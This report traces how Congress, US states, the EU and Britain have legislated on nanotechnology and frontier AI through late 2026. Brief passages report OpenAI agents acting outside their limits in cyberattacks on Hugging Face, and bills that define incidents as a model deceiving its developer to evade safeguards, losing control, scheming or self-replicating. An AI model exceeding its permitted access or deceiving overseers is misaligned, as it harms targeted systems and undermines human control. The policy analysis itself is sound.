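In January 2017 the EPA stopped relying on persuasion and required companies to report on nanoscale chemicals, using a power to demand information that Congress had given it in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Companies that had made or processed nanoscale forms of a chemical in the previous three years had to report once, by August 2018, how much they produced, how they made and used the material, how workers might be exposed to it, and what they already knew about its health effects. Anyone planning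 a new nanoscale form generally had to report 135 days before starting. The rule did not require testing, and it exempted companies with annual sales below $11 million.

The agency also reviews new chemicals before they go on sale, including more than 160 nanoscale ones since 2005, carbon nanotubes among them. In many cases it limited how companies could use the material or required protective equipment for workers. Hardly anyone outside the chemical industry follows these decisions. They are probably the closest the American record comes to the quiet, competent supervision that defenders of the institutions view hope to find.

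The European Union went further. The European Commission said in 2008 that existing law covered the risks in principle. The European Parliament disagreed in a 2009 resolution, and its members wrote nanotechnology into bigger laws that the EU was already revising. Since 2013, cosmetics makers have had to put the word "nano" in brackets after the names of nanomaterial ingredients, and to notify the Commission of most products containing them six months before sale. Food labels have carried the same word since the end of 2014. Since 2018, engineered nanomaterials in food have needed approval under the EU's law on novel foods. The Commission, with the approval of a committee of national officials, also amended the annexes to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Since January 2020, companies have had to give safety information on each nanoscale form of a substance they register.

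These duties recur, and regulators have used them. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer rule out that titanium dioxide, a white food colouring containing some nanoscale particles, damages DNA. The EU banned it from food the following year. Since 2013 France has also required companies to declare each year the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute, whereas the EPA asked most American companies only once.

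### How much of this was oversight

The American programme was designed mainly to promote the technology. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream*, a review of nearly 90 papers on how to govern nanotechnology, finds that early writers often cited the public rejection of genetically modified food and wanted to prevent a repeat. He traces the act's money for public education partly to that fear. When the journalist Andrew Schneider published a series on nanotechnology's dangers in 2010, the initiative's officials replied that "essentially theoretical" risks should be weighed against products and jobs. They added that safety research had grown from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010, though that was still only about 5 per cent of the total. The share has since fallen. "Responsible development", the nearest current category, received $53.9 million in 2024, or 2.4 per cent, and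 would get $15.5 million under the 2026 request.

Bosso argues that deep reform is unlikely without a perceived crisis. Nanomaterials reached the market under environmental laws passed between 1969 and 1976, which Congress has seldom updated because the organised groups around them could not agree on changes. The EPA had not tried to remove a substance from the market under the chemicals act since 1991, when a federal court overturned most of its asbestos ban. The benefits of a new technology are immediate, while its harms are uncertain and may take decades to appear, so pressure to loosen or delay rules usually outweighs pressure to tighten them. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* changed pesticide policy, and mad cow disease changed European food safety policy, because each shook public confidence in the old system.

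Bosso's own paper contains a partial exception to his argument. As he was finishing it, Congress reformed the chemicals act with surprisingly little trouble and no disaster to prompt it. Environmental groups and chemical companies had both come to want a new law, and the companies gained some preemption of state rules. Bosso regards the changes as modest, which preserves his argument but makes it harder to test, since one could call any reform without a crisis modest. The European rules are a better counterexample, because the EU imposed real duties on nanomaterials although they had caused no crisis. However, members of the Parliament behind those rules remembered mad cow disease and genetically modified food.

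The reply to Bosso is that nanotechnology was lightly controlled because it needed little control. The feared harms have not appeared at scale. Grey goo remained fiction, and billions of people have received Covid vaccines that use fatty nanoparticles to carry genetic instructions into cells. Drug regulators assessed those vaccines under their ordinary procedures. Bosso himself expected that people would soon stop talking about "nano" and discuss each product as a drug, a pesticide or a material, leaving it to the agency and campaigners already responsible for that kind of product. On this view, legislators reasonably lost interest and were right to leave specialists in charge.

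That reply is convincing for medicines, which companies must test before selling, but less so for dust that workers breathe in. Studies in mice have found that some long, stiff carbon nanotubes cause damage like that of asbestos, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type as possibly carcinogenic to humans. Asbestos diseases typically take twenty to forty years to develop, and factories have made nanotubes in large quantities only since the mid-2000s. No cases are known, but finding any also depends on someone looking for them, which in the United States is mainly the job of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The institute's nanotechnology work received $10.5 million in 2024 and would receive nothing under the 2026 request. A permanent AI body would have the same weakness, since a government can keep an institution going while cutting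 the part that looks for harm.

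## How legislatures have handled frontier AI since 2017

Congress passed its one major nanotechnology law at the height of the excitement and then left the subject to the agencies. Its record on AI is almost the reverse. It set up commissions and research programmes while few voters cared about AI, and since 2023 it has held many hearings without passing a law on the safety of the most capable models. Three American states and the European Union have passed such laws.

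### Caucuses and commissions, 2017 to 2022

In May 2017 John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, started an AI caucus in the House, an informal group with no power over bills. That December they and Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, among others, introduced the FUTURE of AI Act, which would have created a committee to advise the Commerce Department. The bill never got a vote. Senators Martin Heinrich and Rob Portman started a Senate caucus in March 2019.

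Congress did more through the annual defense bills. The one passed in 2018 created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2021 the commission reported that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI. By then the National AI Initiative Act, part of the defense act for 2021, had created a White House office to coordinate research and a committee to advise it, much like the arrangement for nanotechnology. The act also required the standards agency NIST to write guidance on managing AI risks for companies to use voluntarily, but none of these laws imposed safety duties on companies that built AI.

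### Hearings and closed forums in 2023

On 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Altman suggested that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licences. In July Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned the subcommittee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. In September the two senators published a framework, rather than a bill, centred on an independent licensing body.

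Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, preferred to teach senators in private, and held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman attended the first, and one of the last dealt with what the organisers called doomsday scenarios. Hawley objected to the closed doors and stayed away from the opening session. The forums took up many hours of senators' time but are not included in counts of committee witnesses.

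The executive branch moved faster than Congress. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about safety tests on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a rough proxy for a model's cost and power. The Commerce Department set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST soon afterwards. Congress did not write the reporting duty or the institute into law, so the next president could undo both.

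### A roadmap in Washington and a veto in California

In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that recommended spending $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and left it to the committees to write the rules. In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that would have required companies to assess the risks of their most consequential AI systems and certify their own compliance. In December a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, produced 89 recommendations.

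That month a bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney also introduced the most demanding federal bill of the period. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, the advanced chips used to train them and the companies that rent out computing power. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The serious attempt to legislate was SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms" such as a mass-casualty weapon or $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued those who did not. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic, after winning amendments, judged that its benefits probably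 outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed it by roughly three to one in August 2024.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Critics of the bill similarly objected that a threshold based on computing power would eventually catch routine work and miss small, efficiently trained models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This is a fair objection to the threshold, but it is at least as good a reason to widen the bill as to reject it.

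### Safety loses favour, and the ban on state laws fails

Interest in regulating frontier AI fell sharply over the following months. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. In May Altman testified again before a Senate committee, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and this time he said that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the same shift at international meetings, from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

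Congress also came close to barring states from regulating AI. On 22 May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senate rules limit such a bill to budgetary matters, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a fellow Republican whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

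The senators were less united than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to strike the ban once the deal had collapsed, and many Republicans still wanted a single national rule. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026), the Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the main House bills, recounts how the White House next tried to put the ban into a defense bill. When that failed too, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. He also called for draft legislation, since a president cannot cancel a state statute by order.

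Hawley and Blumenthal had meanwhile narrowed their 2023 outline into the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control, and would bar companies from deploying models that had not gone through the testing programme. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the department would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the results, covering matters such as self-replication and scheming. The choice of department makes some sense because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but the bill would also give an energy agency the power to block commercial software.

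### California, New York and Illinois

Wiener returned with a weaker bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, follow those published practices, and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June. The AI super PACs later fought over the congressional run of Alex Bores, one of its two authors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

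The table compares the two laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed. Most of its figures for the California measures come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
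| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the model's computing; 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 2027 |

Supporters of preemption argue that without it, companies would face conflicting state rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that New York avoided this by building directly on California's approach. Illinois then went further than either state. Its legislature passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and the bill had become law by October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared the three states' laws. Trahan describes it as the first American law to require yearly independent safety audits of frontier labs, which restores part of what Newsom had vetoed. The audit requirement gives companies a stronger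 reason to want a federal law, and it does the same for legislators who think audits should not depend on Illinois.

### June 2026: an order, a ban and a draft bill

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme for federal agencies to examine new frontier models, in some cases up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the government now licenses models in practice.

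An administration that opposed regulation had thus, without asking Congress, taken stronger action against a frontier model than any AI law then in force allowed. Export-control law was not written for this purpose. It let the government act in days, but it had no test for when a model is too dangerous and no published procedure for restoring access to one.

Obernolte and Trahan released their own plan on 4 June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with four other members behind it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety framework for "catastrophic risk", which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or of over $1 billion in property damage. According to the Office of Rep.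 Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the draft would also:

- put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the former AI Safety Institute, into law with $100 million a year for three years;
- have the centre license independent organisations to audit the large developers;
- give whistleblowers a right to reinstatement and double back pay;
- make employers state in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor.

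In return, for three years Congress would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but not state laws on how people use AI.

Few people on the safety side accepted the draft's federal protections in exchange for preempting state law, and most of the opposition was to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group had already been running advertisements against it in Trahan's own state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said its protections were too thin to justify overriding the states.

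### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft down to its frontier provisions and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes three tiers of companies, with each higher tier adding duties to those of the tier below.

A company that has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier developer. It would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents. These include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run the model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards.

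Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, counted over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit. The June draft had used only a revenue threshold, which was ten times as high. The new test would cover a lab that has raised billions but sells very little.

The top tier begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Companies in this tier would have to retain a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" with access to unredacted records at any time. If the organisation judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict work on the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the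 Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost the company $10 million a day.

Two of the bill's provisions deserve more notice than they have had. The independent organisations would check whether a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is looser than it sounds, because a company that expects its model to cure cancer could use it to justify considerable danger. The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The summary doesn't mention Anthropic, but this clause would rule out a repeat of what the Commerce Department had done to the company six weeks earlier, at least on those grounds.

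Preemption now covered fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and the summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. The summary gives no end date, although Roll Call was still describing a three-year limit in September. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation again objected to preemption and also criticized the lack of a whistleblower channel, which the June draft had at least partly provided.

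HB9925 went to two House committees on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026), lists no later action.

### The September alarm

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. The warnings followed recent cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by OpenAI agents acting outside their limits. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leadership for a vote on their testing bill, which had sat for a year.

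Lieu was promoting a bill with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). It goes further than the testing bill, which is mainly meant to gather information, and it would give power to a different department than the FRONTIER Act would. Congress therefore had three bipartisan plans for supervising the same handful of companies, under the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. Each would fall to different committees, whose chairs seldom give up jurisdiction willingly.

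A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, dealt with AI systems that help to build their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presented it as a direct response to Pacing the Frontier, a statement that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed in July. The statement asked the government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The bill would have the federal AI centre track how much AI research is done by AI systems, and let government testers request companies' internal figures. It would not slow development itself, but any deliberate slowdown would require such measurements.

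On 16 September seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Obernolte and Lieu, wrote to the House leaders of both parties. They called the incidents "warning shots" and said committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan bills (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The leaders did not act on the letter before the election. The Speaker and the president both played down the danger, and the House left for a six-week recess.

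The Senate did no better. Thune, now majority leader, was working on a new bill with Klobuchar and said he would see whether it gained support. John Barrasso, the Republican whip, did not expect a vote. Several Republican senators said their weekly policy lunch on 15 September included no in-depth discussion of AI regulation, a few days after the subject had dominated the news.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles on 7 October. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes an approach built around government testing. Cantwell had already told the Senate that she wanted independent tests and strong federal standards, and she opposed overriding the states in favor of a weak federal standard. Her views matter more now than in October because Democrats won the Senate and she is in line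 to chair the committee.

### After the midterms

Democrats took both chambers on 3 November. Trahan reads the result as a mandate for AI rules, citing exit polls and more than 40 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, all but one of which ended in favour of limits. The ballot measures are good evidence that people dislike data centres near their homes, but much weaker evidence of what they think about audits of frontier models. An incoming majority also has a strong incentive to interpret its win as a mandate.

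On 19 November Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act. The main difference is that states could add stronger rules to the federal minimum. Many of Trahan's critics had wanted her to take this position, which Maloy presented as leaving room for Utah. The sponsors have not yet published the bill's text.

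Trahan has also been revising the FRONTIER Act. By her account, the new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest labs, require developers to report near misses as well as incidents, and let the government order specific corrections or pause a model if its developer had not done enough about catastrophic risk. It would also address the danger of AI systems improving themselves. She now calls her July provisions "table stakes." Her essay leaves open whether the new version will still override state laws.

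### Europe and Britain

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The first draft sorted AI by use, with strict duties for systems in areas such as hiring or policing, and barely covered general-purpose models. ChatGPT prompted the European Parliament to add duties for these models in the version it backed by 499 to 28 in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation because they were worried about their own young AI companies. The compromise passed the Parliament by 523 to 46 in March 2024, and the act entered into force on 1 August.

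Every company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce any risks found, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The Commission's power to impose fines began in August 2026.

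The rest of the act has been delayed. In November 2025, under pressure from companies and with technical standards running late, the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses, due in August 2026, to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. The duties on general-purpose models, which were added because of ChatGPT, were not postponed, so they applied before much of the Commission's original proposal.

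Britain has a well-regarded body for testing AI models but no statute on frontier AI. The government set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023. The institute can test models only with developers' permission. That November, the government also hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the intention in vaguer terms. Ministers then delayed the bill, first to consult and later to consider a broader one that would also cover copyright, and they have yet to introduce it.

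### What had become law by December 2026

None of the federal bills on frontier models has reached a floor vote in either chamber, and those already introduced will expire when this Congress ends. Congress has instead enacted laws on other AI issues. The Take It Down Act of May 2025, which the House passed 409 to 2, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed a companion measure in January 2026 that would let victims sue the makers of such images. The defense act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities. That is probably the closest any federal statute comes to the subject of the FRONTIER Act, and it binds only the Pentagon.

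The federal testing centre still depends on executive decisions and annual spending bills. Trahan's essay calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently its third name in about three years.

Publicity about AI may not have peaked yet, so it is unclear whether AI passes the three-year test. The events of 2026 would be enough if the peak came in 2023, but that date is hard to defend after September, when the warnings reached people who had paid no attention to Schumer's forums. The essay in which Trahan sets out her plans also belongs to a series on 2028 as "the AI election". Each of the other four technologies went through a period when the public had largely lost interest, which showed whether legislators would keep working on it anyway.

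AI came closest to a period of fading hype in 2024 and 2025. The lull was mild because investment and everyday use kept growing, though interest in safety fell. Congress passed no legislation on frontier models during the lull and nearly stopped the states from passing their own, but California and New York passed laws.

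## How much attention to AI is attention to catastrophic risk

American states enacted 144 AI laws in 2025, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Two were the frontier laws of California and New York, and nearly half of the others dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. A legislature can therefore spend a lot of time on AI and very little on catastrophic risk, the danger of large-scale harm from highly capable AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control.

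People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI disagree over whether attention to other AI issues helps them. Some argue that it does, because a legislator who has spent a year on chatbots knows the companies' lobbyists, has staff who understand how companies test models, and has wording on audits or incident reports that a later bill can reuse. Others argue that these issues use up limited committee time and legislators' limited willingness to fight the industry. Deepfakes, children's safety, jobs, data centres and competition with China all have more voters or lobbyists behind them than catastrophic risk does. A member who has voted on one of these can also tell constituents that Congress has acted on AI.

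If attention to other AI subjects helps legislatures address catastrophic risk, the legislatures that do the most on AI should be the first to pass frontier laws, and those laws should reuse tools written for other harms. If the other subjects crowd out catastrophic risk, work on frontier models should shrink when one of them grows.

### What Congress has enacted

*Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* (Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam, 2025) sorts the AI legislation that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. Its annotators tag each document by the use of AI, the method of governance, and the risks and harms it addresses.

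The analysis covers 147 documents, each either a whole law or a single AI section of a longer one. Of these, 111 come from annual defense acts and 36 from 19 other laws. The most common area of use was military and public safety. One typical section orders a pilot programme on using AI to plan aerial refuelling.

Most of the documents commission studies or evaluations, fund research and training, bring people together, or call for further guidance. Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam found very few that set performance requirements or created new institutions. One exception is an AI Security Center inside the National Security Agency, which writes guidance on defending AI systems against attack. Supporters of broad attention could fairly say the center provides useful expertise, even though it has no power over the companies that build frontier models.

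Safety was the third most common risk in the documents, after security and reliability. But the tag is much broader than catastrophic risk, covering any harm to life, health, property or the environment. It applies to both a review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks and measures to keep military systems working where GPS is unavailable. Counting every "safety" provision as attention to catastrophic risk would greatly overstate that attention.

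Enacted law has changed little since March 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counts 37 AI sections in the defense act for 2026. One creates the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI, which must develop policies for adopting such systems and reducing their risks. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Other sections remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems and promote the use of data and AI at diplomatic posts. Bills have changed more, because members introduced the FRONTIER Act and competing bills after the Georgetown analysis ended.

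Bills from before then look much like the laws. In Grossmann (2025), *Making AI policy*, a podcast interview, the political scientist Heonuk Ha describes sorting 204 federal AI bills from 2021 to 2024 with topic modelling, in which software groups texts by the words they share. The five groups were technology and innovation, government operations and content regulation, research and education, data governance, and health care. None of the groups was catastrophic risk, but Ha set the number of groups at five and the software read only short summaries, so a rare subject would have disappeared into a larger group. His result shows that catastrophic risk was a small subject in Congress in those years, but it cannot show how small.

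### Which arguments moved members of Congress

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested which ways of framing AI members of Congress took up when the public did. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keyword lists to mark each message or article as using an innovation frame (jobs, growth and research), an ethics frame (bias, rights, transparency and safety), a competition frame (mainly the contest with China), or more than one of these.

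He then compared the weekly totals. When public messages about AI rose by one standard deviation, roughly a typical fluctuation, members of Congress posted about 22 per cent more on AI in the same week. The increase was 20 per cent for messages with the innovation frame, 13 per cent for ethics and 4 per cent for competition, though the ethics and competition figures were not statistically distinguishable from zero. A second model, which looked at the weeks that followed and included the newspaper, gave much the same pattern. Congress had very little influence on the public.

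Schiff concludes that the public can draw Congress's attention to AI, but only by talking about AI in general or its economic side. That would discourage anyone trying to draw attention to AI's dangers, but the evidence for this limit is thin. Members posted fewer than ten messages about AI in an average week, so the gap between 20 and 13 per cent could easily be due to chance. People who use the hashtag #AI are also an unusual sample of the public, and posting a message takes a member even less effort than introducing a bill.

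Schiff's figures also show that members of Congress took up ethics without much prompting from the public. The share of Congress's AI messages that used an ethics frame grew from almost none to about half over the three years, while the share of public messages that did so rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. The competition frame grew from almost none of Congress's messages to about a quarter. Journalists, experts and officials may have influenced the growth of both frames more than the public did.

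The study has no separate category for catastrophic risk, and Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame became popular only later, so the study cannot settle how Congress responds to warnings of disaster. The alarm of September 2026 suggests that such warnings can at least produce letters, statements and pressure for a vote within days. That month fits well with Schiff's broader finding that congressional talk about AI rises when public talk does.

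### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She coded 15 hours of testimony by theme to find beliefs that witnesses and senators shared. By her count, ten of the sixteen participants represented the technology industry, although she gives the total as 21 elsewhere.

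She found three shared beliefs. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, and senators repeated witnesses' hopes of curing cancer with fewer qualifications. The second was that nobody could stop AI. Blumenthal said of a proposed pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The third was that American companies were building technology that carried American values, so heavy regulation would help China.

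Leach argues that promises about the future distracted senators from existing harms such as scams, discrimination and environmental damage. This reverses the usual complaint that present problems crowd out speculative ones. However, the speculation she documents is mostly about benefits, so it is poor evidence that warnings of catastrophe distracted senators. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which were already current problems.

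The hearings spent some time on catastrophic risk. The three witnesses at the second hearing were Russell, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Russell and Bengio had signed an open letter that year asking laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months. Leach was looking for shared beliefs, so she did not measure how much of the testimony concerned catastrophic risk.

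Her claim that a sense of inevitability kept senators from considering real limits is too strong. Blumenthal and Hawley published their licensing framework less than two months after the second hearing, and by 2026 members of both parties were proposing powers to shut a model down. The belief about competition has lasted better, as the Paris speech and the "Winning the AI Race" hearing of 2025 showed. It is also the one most likely to hurt frontier bills, because it gives members a reason to vote against them as well as another subject to discuss.

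### One year of state laws, sorted

The answer is more exact for state laws in 2025. MultiState tracked 1,208 AI bills across all fifty states that year, 144 of which became law, and sorted the laws by what they require and who must comply. The table adds a column for laws that would change how a frontier developer handles catastrophic risk.

| What the law does | Laws | Share of total | Laws on a frontier developer's handling of catastrophic risk |
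|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts deepfakes | 67 | 47% | 0 |
| Puts duties on private developers or users of AI | 28 | 19% | 2 |
| Contains no mandate, such as a law setting up a study group | 27 | 19% | 0 |
| Puts duties only on public bodies | 22 | 15% | 0 |

The deepfake laws mostly ban or punish particular uses, so a developer could comply with all of them without considering biological weapons or loss of control. The laws for public bodies cover matters such as whether police in California disclose that AI wrote a report. A study group could look into catastrophic risk, but it could not bind anyone. Most of the 28 private-sector laws cover one profession or one use. Texas's AI act was originally much broader, but legislators removed many of the duties on companies before passing it.

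That leaves two laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make up 1.4 per cent of the year's AI laws. Montana also passed a law on AI in critical infrastructure, but companies can satisfy it by following federal requirements. Counting it with the other two would be generous, and would raise the share to only 2 per cent.

The percentage depends heavily on which laws are counted. The two acts are 7 per cent of the laws that put duties on private companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), which leaves out criminal statutes and bills that mention AI only in passing, found 210 bills that could affect private developers and users. Of these, 20 had passed, so the two acts are 10 per cent of the laws it counted.

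Bills that failed give a similar picture. The Forum found frontier bills in only five states that year: California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Rhode Island. Students at the University of Florida sorted the year's state bills by theme for the Public Utility Center's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (2026). Their largest groups were:

- government use of AI, with 223 bills;
- consumer protection, with 113;
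- labelling and transparency, with 91;
- child safety, with 72;
- biometrics and deepfakes, with 64.

The last figure is lower than MultiState's count of deepfake laws enacted by states that year, so the two sources must have defined their categories very differently. Catastrophic risk is not in the Florida top five, and it could hardly have been, since only five states had frontier bills.

A share of 1 or 2 per cent understates what legislatures have done about catastrophic risk. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a single California law reaches most of them, whereas every state that wants to punish deepfakes needs its own statute. Counting laws also gives a law creating a study group the same weight as the RAISE Act, which took months to negotiate. The count is better evidence of how few legislatures have taken up the subject than of how much they have achieved.

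### The mix in 2026

Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 AI laws and 28 data-centre laws by 1 July, compared with 121 and 27 at the same point in 2025. His centre at New York University uses a wider definition than MultiState, so its totals don't match the table. The biggest change was in companion chatbots, programs designed to act as a friend or partner. Two states had passed laws on them in 2025, and 14 such laws had passed by mid-2026, eight of them in Republican-controlled states.

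Frontier models got much less attention. Early in the year, *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, had described growing scrutiny of them. Babwah Brennen found that by July Connecticut had enacted protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, and Illinois had passed its audit bill, which was not yet law. Together the two measures would again make up about 2 per cent of the total.

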